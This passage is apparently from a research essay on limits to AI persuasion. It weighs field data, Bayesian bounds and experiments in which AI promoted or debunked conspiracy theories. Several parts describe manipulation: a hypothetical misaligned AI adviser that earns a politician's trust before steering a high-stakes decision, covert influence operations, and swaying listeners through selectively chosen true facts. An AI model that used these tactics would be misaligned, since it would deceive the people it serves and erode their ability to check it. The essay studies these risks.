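Low response rates greatly reduce an AI's average effect. In the 2026 contest with human experts, AI moved listeners by 12.9 points. If it had the same effect on the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied to the campaign's texts, the average shift among all targeted voters would be about 0.2 points. Doubling the effect on those who replied would add another 0.2 points, while raising the reply rate to 10% would add more than 1 point.

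Simon argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is harder. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. Most of the money presumably goes on reaching people, since AI's words cost almost nothing and the saving would be far larger if talking were the main expense.

Tadepalli also looks for effects in the world at large and finds almost none:

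- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.
- OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models described five of them. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, because nobody else was replying.

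These observations are weaker evidence than the response rates. AI may have made ads cheaper to produce without making them more persuasive. Polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a small gain from AI. OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, which were probably among the clumsier ones.

None of this compares AI with people under the same conditions. A human volunteer who texts a stranger about an election is often ignored too. If 1.7% of people reply to a chatbot and 2% to a volunteer, AI could still be more persuasive once a conversation starts.

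Linch gives the real-world evidence more weight than the experiments. In October 2026, he rated AI's skill at persuasion, in his broad sense of the word, somewhere between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), he adds that people whose jobs depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office workers. If AI already did most of their work better than they could, he would expect them to adopt it as eagerly as software engineers have.

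Linch's main counterexample is the secret experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where the AI accounts did better than about 98% of human users. Some of them lied about their identity, claiming for instance to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks this makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI for serious harm would also lie. Attention was also plentiful, since people post on the forum to have their views challenged. The results suggest that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory when they want to hear an argument, and that its main obstacle elsewhere has been getting people to listen.

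### Influence that would be hard to see

Hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots, so a chatbot used for persuasion would already have an audience, but the right subject would have to come up. Velez and colleagues report that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues. At the same proportions, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about half a million on elections and nearly six million on politics more broadly. However, the people who raise politics are probably those who care most about it, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

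If a chatbot raises the subject itself, people may notice that it is trying to persuade them. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which made the news. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues built was much subtler, but people rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group's chatbot, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

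Those differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The researchers could detect them by averaging over about 2,000 people, but no single user could have been sure that anything was wrong. Users also didn't trust or use the chatbot any less during the eight weeks. A company might therefore get away with mild bias for a long time unless outsiders checked. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in its answers.

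An AI adviser that serves one important person would be harder to audit. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician who dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician's approval rating collapses, and the AI spends hours helping to repair the damage. The politician learns to listen when the AI objects. Later, over a month, the AI presents evidence that calls for a high-stakes decision.

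In the accumulation model, this adviser spends years raising e instead of using it. A researcher who measured the politician's opinions during that time would find no persuasion, because the AI had given only good advice. The field experiment slightly supports the idea that trust builds up through ordinary use. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first month. Later, those who trusted it moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who didn't, though this difference could be chance.

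Slow influence is hard to observe, so large effects might exist without anyone having found them, but that difficulty isn't evidence that they do. If AI had already moved a large part of the public by several points on some issue, ordinary opinion polls should have detected the shift, even if nobody could identify the cause. Polls could completely miss influence over a few powerful people, however.

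### When someone answers back

People seem to argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking with another person. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed or that it has no real opinions, so they see little point in trying to change its mind.

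This supports the premise that nobody answers back, at least for opinions people don't hold very strongly. It probably doesn't explain why AI beat human experts, because nobody told those listeners whether their partner was human, though some may have guessed.

Rival persuaders are a bigger obstacle. Suppose an AI talks to a voter every month in favour of a new tax. Each conversation moves her 5 points, and half of her total shift lasts until the next month. With no opposition, her shift would eventually level off at 10 points. If a second AI argues against the tax each month and moves her 4 points the other way, the net effect is 1 point a month and her shift levels off at 2. If the two AIs are equally persuasive, she stays where she started.

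Neither AI has become less persuasive. An experiment comparing either one with a control group would still measure that AI's full effect, because participants would hear only one side. This may partly explain why large effects in experiments don't produce landslides in elections, where both sides campaign.

The rival could also be a human. In the 2026 contest, human persuaders moved listeners by 7.3 points, while AI moved them by 12.9. If opposing effects simply subtract, a human arguing against the AI would cancel more than half of its effect.

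In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower participants' belief, but a later correction reversed the increases.

The correction worked because the same people heard it. If a rival reaches only 30% of the first AI's listeners and completely cancels its effect on them, the average shift falls only from 10 points to 7. Public campaigns usually have opponents with money and a reason to reply. But a pensioner on the phone with a fraudster hears no opposing view, and neither does someone who privately asks a trusted chatbot for advice about a job or a marriage. Persistence would help an AI most in conversations like these, where the listener has come by choice and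 no rival knows there is anything to answer.

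## Whether listeners' ability to judge truth limits persuasion

A listener who hears only one side can still ask whether it is true. If people are good at judging that, there may be a limit to persuasion that no speaker could pass. Arguments for such a limit draw on evolution and probability theory.

### The argument from evolution

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier wrote *Not Born Yesterday*, a book against the idea that people are gullible. He explained its main argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group with a popular podcast. It runs roughly as follows:

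1. Animals that gain nothing from listening to others evolve to stop listening, much as animals that live in caves lose their sight.
2. Humans take in far more information from each other than other apes do, so our ancestors must have gained from it on average.
3. They could gain only if they could tell good information from bad.
4. People therefore have mental checks on what they hear, and a message that fails those checks won't persuade them.

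Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the checks people make on what others tell them. People compare a claim with what they already believe, consider who is making it and what that person stands to gain, and weigh any arguments for it. Mercier prefers the term "open vigilance" because he thinks the checks exist mainly to let people accept more. A chimpanzee usually ignores a human who points to help it find something. People can safely look where someone points because they can usually tell whom to trust. Mercier therefore thinks our ancestors started out stubborn and became more open as they got better at checking. He rejects the idea of an arms race in which gullible listeners slowly learned to resist.

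If Mercier is right, people who can't check a message should ignore it rather than believe it. He gives an example from biology. A foetus and its mother both produce huge amounts of hormones as they compete over how much nourishment the foetus gets. The foetus can't reliably signal how much it needs, so it gets no more nourishment than it would if neither produced those hormones.

The weak point is the phrase "on average". Suppose a person hears 100 messages, of which 95 each benefit her by 1 unit and 5 each harm her by 10 units. Believing all of them would still leave her 45 units better off than listening to nobody. Checks that evolved under these conditions could be good enough for ordinary life and still miss a rare, very harmful kind of persuasion.

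Mercier once gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor and to have lost his wallet. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, from an anthropology blog, uses this story against him. It is awkward to call a respectable-looking man a liar, and con artists depend on that. The reviewer agrees with Mercier that people aren't gullible, but thinks their vigilance has led deceivers to develop more elaborate performances, such as those of shamans. People also readily accept messages that fit what they already believe. Mercier's argument is good evidence that persuasion is hard, but the failure of most attempts doesn't establish a maximum.

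### The argument from probability

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a maximum for how much a speaker can persuade a Bayesian listener. This is an idealized person who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and knows how the speaker chooses what to say.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts anyone she thinks is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without further evidence, she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must report the results in full.

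If his investigations always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 of every 100 defendants. He can do better with a vaguer investigation that produces these results:

| | Report points to guilt | Report clears the defendant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the 60 defendants with a bad report are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She does so even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

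He can't get more than 60. The judge ends up 50% sure of guilt for 60 defendants and 0% sure for the other 40, so her average belief is 0.6 × 50% = 30%, where it started. Evidence can't change any Bayesian listener's expected average belief. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she would already be more confident. So reports that raise her belief must be balanced by others that lower it.

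The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let p be the listener's starting belief, t the belief she needs before she acts, and q the share of cases in which she reaches t. Her belief can't be below zero in the remaining cases, so her average belief is at least q × t. Since the average must equal p:

share persuaded ≤ p / t

The share also can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 if she already believes enough to act. For the judge, the bound is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

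This formula doesn't depend on the speaker, so a superintelligent prosecutor could not get past 60 either. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would gain him more, even if he were free to lie, because the judge knows he might be lying and discounts what he says.

For false claims, the bound is lower. A message can make a Bayesian listener more confident only if the speaker would send it more often when the claim is true than when it is false. At best for him, he always sends it when the claim is true, and Bayes' rule then gives:

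share persuaded of a false claim ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/t

For the judge, this is 0.3/0.7 × 0.5/0.5, or 43%, which matches the 30 convictions among 70 innocent defendants. The table gives both bounds for other listeners.

| Starting belief | Belief needed to act | Most that can be persuaded overall | Most that can be persuaded if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% | 5% |
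| 5% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% | 49% |

A careful listener who needs to be 95% sure of something she finds unlikely is almost impossible to fool. But many requests require much less confidence. Someone may open a link if she thinks there's a 2% chance that it matters, and then even Bayesian reasoning gives her little protection.

### How the bound can fail

Real listeners seldom know how a speaker chose his evidence. Suppose a forensic test matches every guilty person and mistakenly matches 10% of innocent people. The judge believes the prosecutor ran it once, so a match raises her belief in guilt from 30% to 81%. If he did run it once, she would convict 37 of 100 defendants.

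Suppose he secretly runs ten independent tests of this kind on each defendant and reports only one that matched. An innocent person has a 65% chance of at least one match, so the judge convicts about 76 defendants, well above the supposed maximum of 60, even though every result he reports is real. If he invents a match for everyone, she convicts all 100.

An AI is well placed to do the same, because it can choose from an enormous number of facts and the listener can't see which ones it left out. Like the car buyer in the earlier example, she may not even wonder whether anything is missing.

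A speaker can also try to change the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume he can't change what is at stake for the listener, but he might persuade the judge to worry more about guilty people going free. If she then convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 30%, he can get all 100 convictions without changing her beliefs about any defendant. The bound doesn't cover persuasion about what people should care about, which includes much moral and political persuasion.

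For real people, then, the maximum depends on how well they judge speakers, which brings the argument back to Mercier's checks.

### Whether the checks work on a machine

Those checks evolved among people who mostly knew each other. Mercier thinks they are only mildly mismatched to the modern world, and he compares the mismatch to diet. Cheap food is everywhere, yet he estimates that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. Similarly, he thinks people surrounded by bad information sometimes accept it, but more often reject good information. Those who refuse vaccines or believe that an election was stolen have all heard the correct information somewhere and rejected it.

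The comparison is less comforting than he suggests. Obesity is common, so a 10% error repeated every day is enough to do harm. A person who talks privately with a chatbot may also never hear the correct version.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that the mismatch could be much worse with AI. He hypothesizes that chatbots can get past people's vigilance without deceiving anyone. A person who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually studied it, and a person who attends patiently to your problem is making an effort. A chatbot does both with almost no effort, whether or not it is right. People have learned to discount the claims of advertisers, who obviously want to sell something, but they see no such motive in a chatbot.

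Maynard calls a chatbot's fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals". They are real but, unlike the same qualities in a person, they aren't evidence of knowledge or goodwill. He adds that people sometimes ask a chatbot whether an argument is good instead of checking it themselves. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people like, which tends to make the chatbots agree with users.

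*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) also argues that a source is harder to check when it is a chatbot. Listeners can consider what a human speaker stands to gain and how often she has been right before. No such person wrote a chatbot's answer, so readers imagine one and judge her instead. Citations help less than they seem to, because an invented reference looks just like a real one.

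Nobody has directly tested the Trojan Horse hypothesis, as Maynard says. He expects the effect to be weaker when people have been warned, know the subject, face a serious decision or compare several sources. He also points out that people learned much of their scepticism. If they came to distrust advertising over the twentieth century, they may come to distrust chatbots too.

Some experiments test part of the idea by telling some participants that a human wrote an AI's messages. If people judge messages less critically because a chatbot wrote them, the same messages should persuade more when labeled as AI-written.

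In Tomaino's studies, mentioned in the last section, people who thought they were talking with an AI used "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons for their own position. This matters because arguing back reminds people why they hold their view. The AI label's persuasive advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers said that the AI could be persuaded, asked people to try to persuade it, or sent a message that people couldn't answer. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a similar finding by Zakary Tormala and a colleague named Lu. People were more open to opposing messages if they believed an AI had written them, because they thought an AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

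Other researchers have found no advantage, or a disadvantage. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that conversations against conspiracy theories worked about equally well under either label. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policies moved readers by 9.7 points on average, and labeling them as AI-generated made no significant difference. Since those readers couldn't reply, this fits Tomaino's result for one-way messages.

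The clearest conflict is with *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot that argued against COVID-19 conspiracy theories lowered belief by about 7 points when people knew it was an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite. People saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and argued back no less. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a human, which may have exaggerated the human label's advantage by keeping the more trusting participants. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general failure of vigilance towards machines. People may be warier of a chatbot when it discusses their health than when it discusses morning exercise.

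In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested more directly whether an AI's apparent lack of a stake matters, by making it seem politically biased. They had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and argue for the view of most economists. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favoured sources on the opposing political side. The strongest version included a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from the party they opposed.

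People who saw the strongest warning argued back more and changed their minds 28% less than people who saw no warning. So an apparent motive makes people more wary, as Maynard would expect. But nearly three-quarters of the effect remained, which suggests that apparent neutrality isn't the main reason AI is persuasive. The AI was also instructed to be truthful, so much of the remaining effect may have come from good arguments that people had judged fairly.

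### The same AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

To test whether people can tell truth from falsehood in a conversation, researchers need an AI that argues for both. Costello and colleagues used one in the four experiments with 3,996 Americans mentioned in the last section. Each person chose a theory and rated how likely it was to be true, and only people who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory, and in all but the third experiment they allowed it to invent evidence. The table shows the first three experiments.

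| AI | People | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Average fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model without its usual safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 818 | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

These are before-and-after changes with no control group, but earlier work with the same method found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated topic.

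In the first two experiments, truth had no clear advantage on average. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the AI moved people about as far in the wrong direction as in the right one. In the first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments as slightly stronger when it promoted the theory (4.1 out of 5) than when it argued against it (3.8), but ratings from all four experiments taken together favoured the AI that argued against.

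This also tests the Bayesian argument. The judge's average belief that innocent defendants are guilty can't rise, however the prosecutor designs his investigation. With his best design, it falls from 30% to 21%, because the report clears 40 of the 70 innocent defendants. Similarly, if Bayesian listeners had known that the AI would argue for a theory whether or not it was true, their average belief in the false theories should have stayed the same or fallen. Real listeners' average belief in them rose by 13.6 points, although the consent form had warned that some information might be inaccurate. They didn't know the AI's instructions, and that appears to be enough for this limit not to hold.

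When GPT-4o argued for a theory, telling it to be truthful cut the share of false claims from 23% to 6% and cut the rise in listeners' belief by more than half. One reason is that in about 15% of these conversations the AI didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it began presenting accurate facts.

But when it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had in the second experiment, largely by using true statements that pointed to a false conclusion. Among comparable conversations, truth then had an advantage of 3.1 points, with a range of uncertainty from almost 0 to 6. Costello and colleagues treat the third experiment as exploratory because they hadn't preregistered it separately.

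In the fourth experiment, three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points and lowered it by 17 to 25. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored instructions to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. Truth had a large advantage with GPT-5.2 but no consistent advantage with the other three. The same sort of people talked to all four, so the difference came from how the developers had built the models.

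Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The later experiments showed the same pattern. Perhaps this is because good evidence can disprove a false theory, while bad evidence can only make it look plausible.

The scale may explain part of this gap. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, and nobody who started below 40 could fall by 40. The average starting belief was 55, so the first group was probably larger. The researchers also chose this comparison after seeing the data.

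Corrections worked very well. After the AI had argued for a theory in the first experiment, a second AI read the conversation and rebutted the first AI's false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The conditions were nearly ideal, since the correction came immediately and the researchers had just told people that the first AI had probably misled them. A correction that arrives weeks later, from a source the listener doesn't trust, might reduce belief much less.

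People were also more careful about what they would tell others. In the fourth experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 9 points with any model, although with most models private beliefs had moved about as far as when the AI argued against it.

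Mercier would probably expect this. He points out that an employee who has seen her boss shredding documents keeps quiet out of fear, while people who believe that the CIA organized the 9/11 attacks openly accuse it of mass murder. They don't seem to hold their belief the way she holds hers. Being wrong about such a theory in private has almost no consequences, so people may not bother to check it, and they may check harder when their reputation or savings are at risk. A fraudster talking to a pensioner would be a better test than a conversation about the moon landing, but no ethics committee would allow that experiment.

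Maynard speculates that sophisticated people who use AI a lot may be easier for it to influence. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, and people with more education were slightly harder to persuade. Those who trusted AI most were the easiest to persuade.

### What kind of limit is left

The limit on average belief is best understood as a prediction about persuaders whose habits are well known. It doesn't hold for someone who meets a persuader for the first time and doesn't know its methods, though it might hold once they have more experience. If a chatbot always took the same side whatever the facts, people who noticed would learn to discount what it said, as the people who read DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning partly did.

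The evidence for a limit on large changes towards falsehood is somewhat better, since they were less common than large changes towards truth. But at a rate of 7%, 70,000 of every million listeners would still make such a change. We don't know whether false beliefs also fade faster. The fall in belief that Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 lasted at least two months, but nobody has measured how long people keep a false belief that an AI has given them, because researchers correct it straight away.

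The most defensible limit is on persuasion towards falsehood, and it is stronger the more the listener knows about the speaker and the more easily she can hear the other side. It doesn't limit persuasion towards the truth. The judge convicts all 30 guilty defendants, and with good enough evidence she could go from 1% to 99% sure that a particular person was guilty. Mercier likewise says that strong arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind, as when people give up a confident wrong answer to a logic puzzle once someone explains the right one. An AI that knew much more than any human, and could explain what it knew, might therefore be most persuasive with the listeners who are best at judging truth.

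Such listeners would also have good reason to trust it. Suppose a politician acts on a warning only if she is at least 95% sure it is true, and that 99 of every 100 warnings from her AI adviser are true. If she can't tell which one is false, she should act on all 100. Her good judgment limits how often the adviser can mislead her, but it doesn't limit how much damage she can do by acting on the false warning.
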